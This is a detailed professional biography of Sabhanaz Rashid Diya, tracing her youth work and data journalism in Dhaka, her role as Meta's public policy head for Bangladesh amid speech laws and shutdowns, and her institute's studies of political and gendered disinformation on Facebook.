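# Sabhanaz Rashid Diya: a professional biography

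## Education, youth work and data journalism, 2006 to 2020

Sabhanaz Rashid Diya is a Bangladeshi technology policy specialist. She founded and directs the Tech Global Institute, a nonprofit that works to make the design and governance of technology more equitable for the Global South. Before that, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, she was Meta's head of public policy for Bangladesh. Earlier in her career, she worked with a youth organisation in Dhaka, at a newspaper, and for development agencies and the US government.

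For most of that career, Bangladesh was governed by the Awami League under Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina, who held office from 2009 until student-led protests forced her out in August 2024. *Networks of Control* (Turner-Rahman, 2025) describes how the government used surveillance, internet shutdowns and broadly worded speech laws against its critics. An interim administration under Muhammad Yunus replaced that government, and the Bangladesh Nationalist Party took over under Tarique Rahman after the February 2026 election.

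Bangladesh's speech laws matter for everything Diya did later. Police first used Section 57 of the Information and Communication Technology Act, filing 1,271 charge sheets under it between 2013 and April 2018, according to The Daily Star's *When digital rights become a human right*. The Digital Security Act of 2018 then let the authorities search and arrest journalists without a warrant. Anyone could bring a case on someone else's behalf, so people who wanted to prove their loyalty to a minister filed complaints against that minister's critics, as the reporter Zyma Islam recalled in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Mining Social Media and Visiting Morgues to Document Police Violence in Bangladesh*. By June 2023 a government minister put the number of cases at 7,000, according to Freedom House, an American group that rates countries on political and internet freedom. The Cyber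 Security Act replaced the Digital Security Act that year and kept 58 of its 62 provisions.

Many of these cases began with a Facebook post, and the government treated the site as a matter of public order. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2016* (2016), it ordered Facebook and several messaging apps blocked in November 2015. It restricted Facebook again, along with other platforms, during the protests of July 2024. Posts could also set off violence. Freedom House reported that in October 2016 attackers vandalised homes and temples in a religious minority area over a post that seemed to insult Islam. In the second half of 2017, the government sent Facebook 60 requests for user data and received limited data in just under half of the cases. Facebook had no office in the country at the time.

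### The One Degree Initiative

In August 2006 a group of high-school students in Dhaka started a volunteer organisation called 1° Initiative, later the One Degree Initiative Foundation. The name came from their motto that one degree, enough to turn ice into water, can make a huge difference. The Daily Star's *1° Initiative* (2007) listed an executive committee of two, Diya and Zubair Idris, and seven other members. Their first, small projects included selling about 150 cards with artwork by children from a rehabilitation centre for the paralysed and giving street children warm clothes in winter. They also ran a three-month course in basic arithmetic and English for support staff at Mastermind, a Dhaka school, with the school's community service club.

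Later accounts often credit the founding to Diya alone. Khan (2011), in *Students Making a Difference*, called her "founder and general secretary", and The Daily Star's profile of her, *Beyond the Classroom Walls*, mentioned no co-founders. But in *1° of change* (The Daily Star, 2009), Diya and Tushmit M. Hasan, who is also among the nine people on the 2007 list, described the founding as the work of seven teenagers in an empty classroom. A passage that survives in another copy of the article, The Daily Star (2009), gives the early membership as eight. The accounts closest to the event differ on the number, but all describe a group. Diya's name heads the 2007 list and she led the organisation for years afterwards, so it is probably fair to call her the principal founder, but not the sole founder.

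By 2009 the group had nearly sixty members. In the previous year they had set up libraries in three Dhaka schools and one in Jessore, in the south-west, and held a leadership workshop for nearly 300 students at a rural school. They had also begun installing tube wells on raised ground in flood-hit areas, so that people would still have clean water after the next flood.

Mentoring became the core of the work. The Daily Star's *One Degree Initiative*, part of a 2012 supplement, describes how One Degree paired young people and children from different social backgrounds to do community work together, on the theory that equal participation would breed mutual respect. Members also proposed their own projects, and mentors helped make them practical. The leadership changed every two years, and new leaders came from among former members. This work led to a mobile school for children, academic counselling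 in rural areas, and campaigns on health, traffic and pollution. The organisation had branches in Nepal, Canada, Australia and the Middle East.

Diya described the programme's aim modestly, as getting people to act on what they cared about, even if that only meant voting or "thinking twice before clicking LIKE on Facebook". There is otherwise little about technology in the early accounts. One exception is The Daily Star's *A Story of Success*, a profile of another One Degree director, which mentions a project to translate lessons from Khan Academy, the American online school, into Bangla. The Business Standard's *Know about Facebook's Bangladesh affairs officer Sabhanaz Rashid* later gave the foundation's purpose as mentoring 16- to 25-year-olds to develop public service innovations using technology. This biography appeared when Facebook introduced Diya to the Bangladeshi government in 2020,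 and it reads as if she or the company had supplied it. Its emphasis on technology is a little surprising given the early accounts, and may reflect her later career in the field.

The same biography is the source of the largest claims about One Degree's scale:

| | 2012 supplement | 2020 biography |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | over 60, worldwide | over 200, in Bangladesh |
| People reached | over 25,000 children | nearly 1.2 million people |
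| Participants | 1,500 volunteers | over 15,000 young adults mentored, 65% of them women |

The number of projects a little more than tripled, while the number of people reached rose almost fiftyfold. If both sets of figures are right, the 140 or so later projects reached more than 8,000 people each on average, against about 400 before. A medical camp in 2010, one of the larger projects with a reported size, involved about a thousand. The two counts do measure different things, since "impacted" can include anyone a campaign reached, and neither comes with an explanation of how it was made. The 2012 figures are easier to believe, and the 1.2 million is best read as the organisation's own estimate.

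Nearly all of the older evidence appeared in The Daily Star, the English-language Dhaka newspaper for which Diya wrote. She co-wrote the 2009 article, and the 2007 notice ran alongside a first-aid column under her byline. These pieces are good evidence of what One Degree did and when, but they are close to the organisation's own publicity on how well it worked.

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building that housed five garment factories, collapsed. The Daily Star's *BB honours rescuers in Rana Plaza tragedy* reported that 1,132 workers died, most of them women, and 2,438 people were rescued. According to The Business Standard's biography, One Degree supported the victims, and the US government gave Diya and the foundation an award for it later that year. The biography does not name the American agency or describe the help. The claim is plausible, since many civilians joined the rescue and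 Bangladesh's central bank honoured 150 of them, but it rests on the biography, as does a list of fellowships and prizes from the same period.

### Startup Weekend and InHouse

The Business Standard also credits Diya with organising Bangladesh's first startup hackathon, Startup Weekend, and then co-founding InHouse, "the country's first co-working and collaboration space for small, mission-first businesses". Startup Weekend is an international format in which strangers pitch business ideas, form teams and build a prototype in 54 hours.

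Future Startup, a Dhaka publication that covers new companies, gives a different account. Its report from the event, *Startup Weekend Dhaka 2014* (2014), calls the entrepreneur Sajid Islam "the man behind" the weekend, which opened on 14 March 2014 at Hub Dhaka, his shared workspace. *On Building Things From Scratch*, Future Startup's interview with Islam, describes Hub Dhaka as the first coworking space in Bangladesh. Islam had announced the plan for it in November 2013 after failing to find anywhere in Dhaka where a person could turn up and work. The Startup Weekend was Hub Dhaka's opening event, and ice blocks stood in front of fans because the budget covered only two air conditioners.

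The accounts of Startup Weekend can both be true. Future Startup does not call the 2014 event the first, so Diya may have organised an earlier one, or may have worked on the 2014 one in a team that Islam led. The claim about InHouse is harder to defend. The Business Standard places InHouse after Startup Weekend, and if that means the 2014 event, Hub Dhaka was already open. InHouse could then be the first only in the qualified sense of the first such space for small businesses with a social mission. Future Startup's interview is promotional too, but it gives a date, a place and an opening event, while The Business Standard gives none of these for InHouse.

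### Degrees and The Daily Star

Diya took a first degree at Independent University, Bangladesh, a private university in Dhaka. The subjects were economics and film studies according to The Business Standard, but economics and communications according to *Sabhanaz Rashid Diya*, a profile on The Org, which publishes company organisation charts. Universities often teach film within communications departments, so both may describe the same programme. Neither profile dates the degree.

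Diya's second degree, a Master of Public Policy from the University of California, Berkeley, is better documented. She was finishing it in April 2017, according to an author's note in The Daily Star, and The Business Standard lists its focus as data science and technology policy. She probably moved to the United States after April 2015, when she wrote a column looking forward to voting in Dhaka's mayoral election.

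Diya kept writing for The Daily Star throughout this period. The Business Standard credits her with 14 years there, as a reporter, then as sub-editor and columnist. That implies a start in 2006, if counted back from 2020, which is consistent with the first-aid column of May 2007. But she cannot have worked there full-time for all 14 years, since they overlap with both her degrees and her work in the United States. Her author page at The Daily Star lists seven pieces between April 2015 and May 2020, the output of an occasional contributor. Three of them show the interests she had developed and how she worked.

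*How Much Can the Government See?*, published in The Daily Star in April 2017, bases its argument on public records and press reports. In March, the state minister for telecommunications, Tarana Halim, had said the government would ask Facebook for information about Bangladeshi users to curb militancy, and a senior police officer had suggested that Facebook ask Bangladeshis to open accounts with their national identity numbers. Facebook turned both down. Diya compared these requests with the government's purchases of interception equipment, which the press had reported at more than 3 billion taka between 2013 and 2016. She reasoned that the minister would not have needed to keep asking if that equipment had given the government access to everyone's accounts.

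That establishes that the state could not read everything, but not how much it could read, which changed over time. Freedom House noted that reports emerged in January 2023 that the national monitoring centre had bought vehicle-mounted equipment able to intercept encrypted messages. The second half of the column has lasted better. Diya pointed out that prosecuting someone for an "offensive" post took only a keyword search and a vague law, not advanced technology, so the debate should be about the law. She thought the more prevalent threat was users' readiness to hand their data to private companies, one of which she joined three years later. Her reason was that nobody outside those companies knew how they stored or used the data.

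*Mapping the Rohingya refugee influx*, published in The Daily Star in September 2017, is a single map with two paragraphs of text. Hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, were then fleeing into south-eastern Bangladesh. Diya used a dot-density map, with one dot for every 600 new arrivals and the densest concentrations in red. The numbers came from the UN refugee agency and the Inter Sector Coordination Group, the relief coordination body, which estimated that 419,000 refugees were in the camps and settlements on 19 September. The method shows crowding at a glance, which a table of camp populations does not, but the map dates quickly. The figures were ten days old on publication, and new settlements were appearing overnight, according to the text.

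The most ambitious of the three followed a fire in Chawkbazar, in the old part of Dhaka, that killed at least 67 people in February 2019. For The Daily Star's *Trends in Fire Incidents show Lapses in Government Action*, Diya and four contributors worked from two sets of data. Official fire service statistics showed more than 19,000 fires in 2018, with the number rising over the years while deaths and the value of losses had fallen. Nearly 40 percent of the 2018 fires began with short circuits in residential buildings. For the second set the team scraped the newspaper's own archive, meaning that they used software to collect the articles, and took its reports on medium and large fires from 2015 to 2019. They sorted the official response to each into three types:

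- arrests, fines or court orders against owners and violators of safety rules
- state compensation for the affected families
- the appointment of a committee to investigate

In the vast majority of cases, the state had paid compensation of between 20,000 and 200,000 taka, and it had often appointed a committee. People were very rarely held accountable for the fires. After the Nimtoli fire of 2010, which killed 124 people in the same part of the city, investigators had recommended moving chemical warehouses out of Old Dhaka, but the warehouses were still there nine years later.

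The article acknowledges that no independent body could confirm the fire service's numbers, that the team had smoothed or discarded inconsistent figures, and that the archive belonged to a single newspaper. It comes close to identifying a further problem with press coverage. By the team's count, reporters covered fewer than 1 percent of fires, and just under 10 percent of the resulting stories followed up on official action towards survivors. An arrest made three months after a fire could easily have gone unreported, and the analysis would then have counted it as no arrest. The finding that committees rarely led to punishment may well be right, and the fact that the warehouses were not moved supports it, but the archive cannot be used to distinguish weak enforcement from weak follow-up by the press.

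Diya's next column, "The Future of Digital is Human", appeared in January 2020 and opened with a woman who dreads visiting her phone company's service centre.

### Work for foundations and governments

The biographies give no dates for the policy jobs Diya held before Facebook and describe the work only by subject. According to The Org, she started out in cybersecurity and privacy policy at the US Department of Defense, where she also co-authored research. At the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, she led policy and advocacy on the digital economy, data and artificial intelligence, according to APrIGF's *Sabhanz Rashid Diya*, a speaker's biography for the 2024 meeting of the Asia Pacific Regional Internet Governance Forum. The same biography also links the World Bank and USAID, the US government's aid agency, to work on money transmission, encryption and national security, digital trade and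 internet governance, but it is unclear which subjects relate to which organization.

The Business Standard adds Google and the American Civil Liberties Union, and says Diya "advised and worked with" governments in six countries: Bangladesh, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Nigeria and the United States. That phrase could mean anything from a salaried post to a few weeks of consulting. The Oxford Internet Institute's later profile puts the number of countries at more than 20.

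Diya was still a student in April 2017, and The Business Standard reported in 2020 that she divided her time between Seattle, San Francisco and Dhaka. The Gates Foundation has its headquarters in Seattle, so she most likely worked for the foundation between those dates. Her Defense Department work would have come earlier, perhaps during the Berkeley degree. The biographies count her experience from much earlier. APrIGF's "over 16 years" in technology, public policy and ethics goes back to about 2008, and the Oxford Internet Institute's "more than two decades" to 2006 or before, when she was in high school. Both figures must include her youth work and journalism as part of a career in technology policy.

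## Representing Facebook in Bangladesh, from 2020

At a three-hour online meeting on 7 September 2020, staff from Facebook's regional headquarters in Singapore introduced Diya to Mustafa Jabbar, Bangladesh's posts and telecommunications minister, as the person who would look after matters concerning Bangladesh. Facebook's head of safety and a director of public policy also attended, according to *Sabhanaz Rashid Diya made Facebook's Bangladesh affairs officer* (2020), on the news site banglanews24.com. The article dates her appointment to April.

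Jabbar was pleased to have a contact at Facebook. "We can communicate with her very easily and get responses very quickly," he said, according to bdnews24's *Facebook appoints Bangla-speaking Bangladeshi content supervisor* (2020). He also asked Facebook not to carry content about militancy, terrorism and pornography that went against the country's social and cultural norms, according to a government handout summarised in Prothom Alo's *Facebook*. The Daily Star's *Facebook appoints Sabhanaz Rashid as public policy manager of Bangladesh* cites ministry sources as saying that Facebook officials expected a Bengali speaker to respond quickly to issues in Bangladesh. Most of the coverage came from the government, so it is a better guide to what the minister hoped for than to what Facebook had promised.

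Newspapers gave Diya's job different titles. The Daily Star called her public policy manager, Prothom Alo called her country manager, and The Business Standard called her Bangladesh affairs officer. The bdnews24 story called her "supervisor for Bangladeshi content", but The Financial Express changed this to public policy manager when it reprinted the story. Public policy manager is very likely correct, because Facebook had advertised for a public policy manager for Bangladesh in July 2019 and banglanews24.com placed Diya in the company's Public Policy Department. By 2022 the press was calling her head of public policy, the title used in her later biographies.

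### What the job involved

A technology company's public policy team handles its relations with governments, regulators and civil society. It follows draft laws, argues the company's case and passes officials' complaints to colleagues. Other staff write the rules on what users may post, and reviewers apply them. Amber Hawkes, Facebook's Asia Pacific head of safety policy, told reporters that its safety rules "are global and apply to everyone who uses the platform", at a briefing covered in The Business Standard's *'Facebook cares about user safety, privacy'*. The policy roles still appeared to be separate in March 2024, when a Meta delegation visited the Bangladeshi telecoms regulator. The Business Standard's *Meta delegation meets BTRC chairman* lists Ruzan Sarwar, by then the public policy director, separately from two content policy specialists.

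A "content supervisor" would decide which posts stay up. A public policy manager can press a ministry's complaint or explain the local context to reviewers, but doesn't normally make the decision. Anyone who held Diya responsible for a particular post was therefore probably blaming the wrong person or department.

The distinction may have been less clear in practice. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Diya led teams responsible for government relations, content governance, privacy and transparency. "Content governance" could mean negotiating with the government over speech laws or helping decide how Meta applied its own rules in Bangladesh. APrIGF's biography suggests the former, since it describes regulatory and legislative work on hate speech, data protection, online harms, algorithmic transparency, artificial intelligence and competition. Both descriptions date from after she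 left the company, and neither mentions the quick responses that Jabbar had looked forward to.

### Shutdowns and communal violence

The government could block Facebook entirely but could not delete individual posts. In September 2021 a High Court judge criticised the Bangladesh Telecommunication Regulatory Commission (BTRC) for failing to remove content that violated people's privacy. Jabbar replied that the regulator had "no authority and ability to block any content from these international platforms", according to Freedom House's *Bangladesh*. The same problem had come up in December 2020, when the High Court told the authorities to block the Facebook and YouTube pages of Kanak Sarwar, a Bangladeshi journalist living in the United States. Sarwar told the Committee to Protect Journalists that the pages were still visible in Bangladesh in mid-December, according to its report *Bangladesh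 High Court directs authorities to "block" journalist's social media channels*. It was unclear whether anyone had contacted Facebook about them.

In March 2021, the government evidently shut off Facebook despite having a familiar contact at the company. Facebook and Messenger were largely unavailable for three days during deadly protests against a visit by the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Jabbar said that law enforcement agencies had restricted them for national security, while the regulator blamed technical glitches, according to Freedom House. Facebook said only that it knew of the restriction and was "working to understand more", NDTV reported.

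In October 2021 mobs attacked Hindus during the Durga Puja festival after inflammatory posts spread, mostly on Facebook. The regulator reportedly ordered mobile internet slowed in six districts on 13 October, and two days later the restriction covered the whole country for about 12 hours. In November four Bangladeshis sent a legal notice to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, giving the company three days to act against misuse of the platform, according to The Financial Express (2021). The Daily Star reported that a High Court bench blamed the regulator, saying the attacks would not have happened if it had stopped fake news from spreading on Facebook. The judges asked why the regulator needed a court order each time, when the Digital Security Act already let it act against such posts. Their view is hard to reconcile with Jabbar's statement that the regulator could not block anything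 on foreign platforms. The law let the regulator demand a removal, but Facebook still had to carry it out.

At an online press conference after the company took the name Meta in 2021, journalists asked what it had done to prevent communal attacks that spread through Facebook. Nawab Osman, its Asia Pacific head of counterterrorism and dangerous organisations, said that what appeared on Facebook was a reflection, "perhaps it's more extreme reflection", of offline realities, according to Prothom Alo's *Offline realities of Bangladesh reflects in Facebook*. He said that the company had Bangladeshi experts who understood the language, culture and market, but admitted that it had to be more proactive. Meta put its safety and security staff at 35,000 and its content reviewers at 15,000 worldwide. Without a number for Bangladesh, where Facebook had about 45 million users according to The Financial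 Express, outsiders could not judge whether there were enough local experts. A platform that shows a more extreme version of public hostility may also be adding to it, which weakens the "reflection" argument.

Diya does not appear in the reports of this briefing, and she seems to have made no public statement on the October violence while in office.

### Requests for data and removals

Meta publishes figures twice a year on what governments ask for. The numbers for Bangladesh rose steeply in Diya's first two years, according to South Asia Monitor's *Facebook* (2020) and The Daily Star's *Bangladesh asked for information on 1,171 users from Facebook* (2022):

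| | January to June 2020 | January to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for user data | 241 | 659 |
| Users concerned | 371 | 1,171 |
| Requests through legal process | 142 | 610 |
| Emergency requests | 99 | 49 |
| Share answered with some data | 44% | 66% |

If both percentages refer to requests, Facebook handed over some data about 106 times in the first period and about 435 times in the second. The Daily Star applies its percentage to accounts, which would change the second number. The increase came entirely from requests made through legal process, while emergency requests halved. This may explain part of the higher success rate, since a request with legal backing is harder to refuse. The rate was still below Meta's worldwide figure of 76 percent. Requests also grew faster in Bangladesh than worldwide, rising by about 26 percent between the second half of 2021 and the first half of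 2022, compared with 10.5 percent globally in Meta's *Transparency Report, First Half 2022* (2022).

The figures do not show whether Diya had any part in the extra disclosures. Meta says it checks each request for legal sufficiency, and there is no evidence that she took part in those checks.

Removals are harder to count. When a post breaks local law but not Meta's own rules, Meta may hide it only in that country. It did this to 118 items in Bangladesh between July and December 2021, according to Freedom House. That number excludes requests Meta refused and posts it deleted under its global rules, even if an official had reported them. In 2024, a year of mass protest and after Diya had left, Meta restricted 4,220 items, mostly after complaints from the telecoms regulator, as Prothom Alo's *Transparency report* shows. That is about 18 times the rate in late 2021.

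Government critics also lost accounts without any official request. Freedom House reports that the profiles of several activists, including the feminist writer Taslima Nasrin, became inaccessible in early 2022 because Facebook had marked them as belonging to dead people. A group calling itself Bangladesh Civilian Force appeared to claim responsibility. In a survey of 17 journalists, bloggers and activists that the Global Network Initiative (GNI) published in December 2020, more than half had lost access to a Facebook account at least once in four years through hacking or false reports. Many said Facebook gave them too little help recovering their accounts. The sample is tiny and the survey covers years before Diya's appointment, but it shows that some users, as well as the minister, wanted faster answers from the company.

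### The draft laws of 2022

In February 2022 the regulator issued draft rules for social media and streaming services. They required companies to remove certain content within 72 hours of a notice, keep user data for 180 days and make messages traceable to their original senders. The Daily Star reported that each company would also need a resident complaints officer, a compliance officer and an agent to deal with the police and the regulator. Violations could bring fines of up to 3 billion taka and five years in prison.

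Rights groups and technology companies both objected. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to the Bangladesh Telecommunication Regulatory Commission* (2022), from an international coalition, asked the regulator to withdraw the draft. Transparency International Bangladesh warned in *'Regulation of Digital Platforms' Policy Can Potentially Make Bangladesh a Surveillance State* (2022) that parts of it could gag free expression. The Bangladesh Legal Aid and Services Trust, a legal aid group, thought the grounds for removal were too close to provisions of the Digital Security Act that commentators already considered arbitrary. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include Meta, complained in *Concerns About Draft Content Regulation in Bangladesh* (2022), among other things, that the penalties targeted company personnel, a direct concern for anyone in a job like Diya's.

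The regulator gave way on some of this. In September 2022 its drafting committee replaced criminal liability with corporate liability, which gave the companies' staff more protection. It also dropped the section that would have forced companies to get around end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. The committee removed the ceiling on fines, saying only that a fine "should not be excessive". But the final draft kept the government's power to order companies to block content, according to The Daily Star's *Stakeholders' consultation mostly ignored in final draft of social media, OTT regulation*.

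A draft data protection law was under discussion at the same time. According to Freedom House, the draft required companies to store data inside Bangladesh and made a national security agency the data protection authority. In Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2022), the campaigner Saad Hammadi objected that vague provisions would give the authorities access to encrypted communications on personal devices. The Asia Internet Coalition, an association of technology companies, also sent the government comments. Its *Industry submission on the draft Data Protection Act 2022, Bangladesh* (2022) opens with the contribution of data to economic growth.

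Diya probably worked on both drafts, since her later biography lists data protection and online harms among the subjects she covered at Meta. She seems to have left no surviving public statement on either draft from her time in the job, so her view of them then is unknown.

### The legal notice of August 2022

On 21 August 2022 Arafat Hosen Khan, a Supreme Court lawyer, served a legal notice on Facebook, YouTube, Diya, the chairman of the telecoms regulator, the head of the Digital Security Agency and the chief of police. He acted for two other lawyers, Nilufer Anjum and Md Ashraful Islam. The notice accused the recipients of failing to remove content that threatened the state's security and public order or tarnished its image, according to The Daily Star's *Legal notice wants fake news, misinfo on Facebook, YouTube removed*. The Business Standard's *Legal notice seeks removal of fake news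 content from Facebook, YouTube* lists the provisions it cited:

- sections 30, 64, 76 and 97A of the Bangladesh Telecommunication Act 2001
- sections 8, 13, 16 and 25 of the Digital Security Act 2018
- section 46 of the Information and Communication Technology Act 2006, as amended in 2013

The lawyers combined two different complaints: that posts incited violence, which Meta's rules prohibit everywhere, and that users were spreading "rumours and propaganda to embarrass the government" and presenting Bangladesh as a failed state. They acknowledged that social media helped people exercise their freedom of speech, according to Bangladesh Post's *Legal notice seeks removal of Facebook, YouTube contents that 'incite public disorder'* (2022). Still, fully meeting the second complaint would have meant hiding political criticism, as the rights groups had feared the draft rules would do that spring.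 Refusing was also risky for Meta, as the shutdown of March 2021 had shown.

The two clients then filed a writ petition with the High Court, again naming Diya as a respondent. Prothom Alo's *HC orders removal of 'fake news' from Facebook, YouTube* gives the filing date as 25 August, but The Business Standard's *HC orders removal of 6 videos from Facebook, YouTube for inciting disorder* gives it as 30 August. On 30 August the court ordered the removal of six items. It gave the regulator, Facebook and YouTube two weeks to comply and report back, The Financial Express reported. It also called for a strategy to verify all news and videos posted on the two sites, which was hardly feasible at their size.

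Prothom Alo described Diya as head of public policy for "Facebook and YouTube Bangladesh", although YouTube belongs to Google. The error suggests how closely she had become associated with social media in general. The notice and the petition appear to be the only public complaints that named her while she was at Meta. In covering them, the press reported no decision she had made about any of the six items. It is unclear whether she replied or whether Meta took the items down.

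## Leaving Meta and founding the Tech Global Institute

Diya left Meta between late August 2022, when the press still called her its head of public policy for Bangladesh, and early January 2024, when the Tech Global Institute (TGI) had already released a study of Facebook. Her biographies give no exact date. She had joined Meta in April 2020, so she worked there for at least two years and four months and at most about three years and nine months. She most likely left in 2023, since setting up the institute and completing the study would have taken time.

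The biographies do not explain the move either. The Oxford Internet Institute lists Meta only as her job before TGI. Diya has since criticised Facebook in a 2025 essay for the news site Rest of World, *Facebook insider's memoir reveals more in what it omits*, which accused a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, of "indifference to repeated warnings" from outside the United States. But Slashdot's *What that Facebook Whistleblower's Memoir Left Out* pointed out that the two women did not work at Facebook at the same time, so the essay is poor evidence of why Diya left.

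### The institute

Neither the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes New Member* (2024) nor Prothom Alo's *Women politicians attacked more on Facebook* says when or where Diya founded TGI. Prothom Alo calls it Canada-based, which could mean that it is registered there, has an office there or has a director who lives there.

Diya is TGI's executive director and a founding member of its board, according to The Org. A nonprofit's board normally supervises its executive director, so TGI depends on its other directors, whom the profile does not name, for independent oversight. None of these accounts names TGI's funders. This omission matters more for TGI than for most charities because readers of its work on Facebook would want to know whether any technology company had paid for it.

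In July 2024 TGI had a network of more than 90 experts in 26 cities. That averages three or four people per city, which suggests individual contributors more than offices, but the figure does not show how many were employees. Fowzia Afroz, the institute's chief of staff and a gender specialist, was one of the staff members who spoke publicly for it that year.

TGI works on platform accountability, responsible and inclusive artificial intelligence, and global internet governance. Its two studies of Facebook around the January 2024 election belong mainly to platform accountability. The second also concerns AI, because the abuse it documented included deepfakes and the researchers found that automated filters worked poorly in Bengali. TGI's internet governance work includes its membership of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), where companies and civil society discuss how to handle government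 demands.

### Facebook as a political battleground

Shortly before Bangladesh's election of 7 January 2024, TGI released "How Facebook Has Become a Political Battleground in Bangladesh", which used Facebook data to compare the Awami League with its main rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP). The study found that both parties had reached millions of people through social media and used different strategies to influence public opinion, according to Global Voices (2024), an international network of writers and bloggers. The Awami League and its allies won almost every seat in the election, which the main opposition parties boycotted because they feared rigging, Gulf Times reported.

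Global Voices does not describe the two strategies or give the sample, the period or separate figures for each party, so it is unclear whether "millions" refers to people who followed a party's page, saw a post or reacted to one. Any of these counts can include the same person several times, and none of them measures whether people were persuaded. Much of the electorate was also not on Facebook. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, estimated that only 44.5 percent of Bangladeshis were online in 2023, although the government's figure was higher.

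Accounts of the wider campaign also differ. Gulf Times described social media as flooded with disinformation, mostly aimed at the BNP. Global Voices also reported a good deal of disinformation, including fake videos of opposition politicians, but less than experts had predicted, possibly because of the boycott. Both accounts could be true if the experts had expected even more.

### The study of gendered disinformation

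TGI published its second study, "From homophobia to assault: The gendered landscape of Bangladesh's political disinformation", on 11 June 2024. The researchers collected public posts from Facebook pages and groups, and the reactions to them, and analysed about 25,000 posts. Collection ended on 15 January 2024. Prothom Alo misprints the starting year, but collection probably began in December 2022, since the results cover most of 2023. If so, some of the posts may date from when Diya still represented Meta.

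The team first tried to find abusive posts with keyword filters. These worked poorly because Bengali is complex and users often mix it with English, according to The Daily Star's *Disinformation campaigns target women and minorities in Bangladesh*. Ordinary words can also serve as insults. *Shamakami*, for example, means homosexual, but political pages used it to demean opponents, and a list of English slurs would not catch it. The researchers therefore built their own collection of harmful terms, had experts review it, and kept testing and extending it.

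They identified 1,400 posts, or between 5 and 6 percent of the total, as gendered attacks. About 70 percent of these were sexual, such as posts calling a woman a sex worker. Another 19 percent attacked people over religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and 10 percent over behaviour such as drinking or going to late parties. In all, 51 people were the targets of 1,887 attacks. Prothom Alo gives these figures for some of them:

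| Target | Gendered attacks |
|---|---|
| Khaleda Zia, then BNP chairperson, her son Tarique Rahman and her two granddaughters | 413 posts |
| Shama Obaid and Rumeen Farhana, BNP politicians | 345 posts |
| Journalists and social media analysts | 323 incidents |
| Sheikh Hasina, then prime minister | 45 attacks |

The granddaughters appeared in more than 150 posts, although neither was active in politics. Hasina also received favourable treatment in 223 cases. Overall, women in the BNP faced ten times as many attacks as women in the Awami League.

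The Daily Star adds that 93 percent of the attacks were on people with no affiliation to the Awami League, and took this as a sign that someone was using gendered abuse strategically to silence dissent. This group includes journalists and analysts, so the BNP's share is below 93 percent, but the imbalance is still very large. Badiul Alam Majumdar, secretary of the civic group Sujan, told Prothom Alo that the Awami League had recruited people to monitor social media before the election, while arrests and court cases had left the BNP in disarray. His explanation seems plausible, but the choice of pages could also have affected the result. A sample with more pro-government pages would contain more attacks on the opposition even if both sides were equally abusive.

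In the study, attacks on women peaked between February and August 2023, at least four months before the vote. They fell in the autumn, rose again in December and dropped in January, though the January figure covers only half a month, which may explain some of the drop. Much of this abuse may have been routine in Bangladeshi politics, with the election adding a smaller increase at the end.

The evidence of coordination was stronger than the evidence of who was behind it. The researchers found 300 identical posts on different pages and groups, and some pages shared material within seconds of its first appearance. More than 700 pages passed off posts as news reports, and 137 of these claimed a link to a political party. But The Daily Star reported that pages claiming to support one party often spread material that favoured another, so a page's stated allegiance did not reliably show who ran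 it.

TGI also criticised Meta for removing such abuse too slowly. Afroz told Prothom Alo that Facebook's software failed to recognise vulgar words when people put stars, hashes or slashes between the letters. The researchers also objected to how Meta treats politicians. Its rules allow harsher comment about public figures than about private people, because Meta considers criticism of the powerful part of free speech, and they do not distinguish between men and women. That is a good reason to give critics of politicians more room, but it hardly covers invented sexual allegations, and most of the posts TGI flagged were sexual.

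Afroz thought the government should examine how well existing laws served women and enforce them better, rather than pass new ones. This was probably wise, given how the authorities had used the Digital Security Act against critics. But according to The Daily Star, the authorities often dismissed complaints from opposition figures, and victims had to disprove the claims made about them.

### Meta's removals and the Awami League's objections

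On 29 May 2024, between the releases of the two studies, Meta announced that it had removed 50 Facebook accounts and 98 pages in Bangladesh for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Meta uses this term for networks that use fake accounts to manipulate public debate. About 3.4 million accounts followed at least one of the pages. Meta found links to "individuals associated with the Awami League party" and to the Centre for Research and Information (CRI), which Global Voices describes as the party's research wing.

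Some of the pages posed as news outlets, using either invented names or those of real outlets, according to The Daily Star's *Meta removes 50 FB accounts, 98 pages linked to AL, CRI*. A few used the BNP's name while attacking the party. The pages posted mostly in Bengali, praising the government and accusing the opposition of corruption and violence. The network also operated on YouTube, X, TikTok, Telegram and its own website, and some of its X accounts were still active when Global Voices wrote about them.

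There is no evidence that TGI's battleground study led to the removals. Meta said they came from an internal investigation into "spammy inauthentic amplification activity in the region". Before the 2018 election, and before Diya joined the company, Meta had also removed pages that imitated news outlets and supported the ruling party.

The Awami League rejected Meta's findings. Tonmoy Ahmed, the coordinator of its web team, whom Meta had linked to the network, made several objections on X, which the news agency UNB reported:

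- Meta had ignored disinformation from the BNP's media team and from accounts that incited violence.
- An outside contractor had written the report and repeated a political party's line.
- Meta had included his verified X account, which could not have been used to run fake accounts on Facebook.

Mohammad A. Arafat, the state minister for information, called the report "shamelessly biased" and told Meta to look into who had written it.

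The complaint about the BNP may well have been a fair criticism of Meta's record. One example in UNB's coverage was a post of 5 January 2024 in which the BNP's verified page blamed the government for arson attacks and accused it of "false-flag operations". But Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour concerns fake accounts, not false statements, so a party that posts a falsehood under its own name does not break it, though it may break other rules. Ahmed's claim about a contractor conflicts with Meta's description of an internal investigation. His point about X is also inconclusive, because a genuine account on one site can belong to a network that uses fake accounts on another.

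The web team also suggested that money explained Meta's choice of targets. The removed network had spent only $60 on advertising, while the BNP's media page had spent $9,751 in a year, more than any other openly political page, according to an earlier study by the research group Digitally Right. But $9,751 is a trivial sum for Meta, and the size of an advertising budget has no bearing on whether the accounts behind it are fake.

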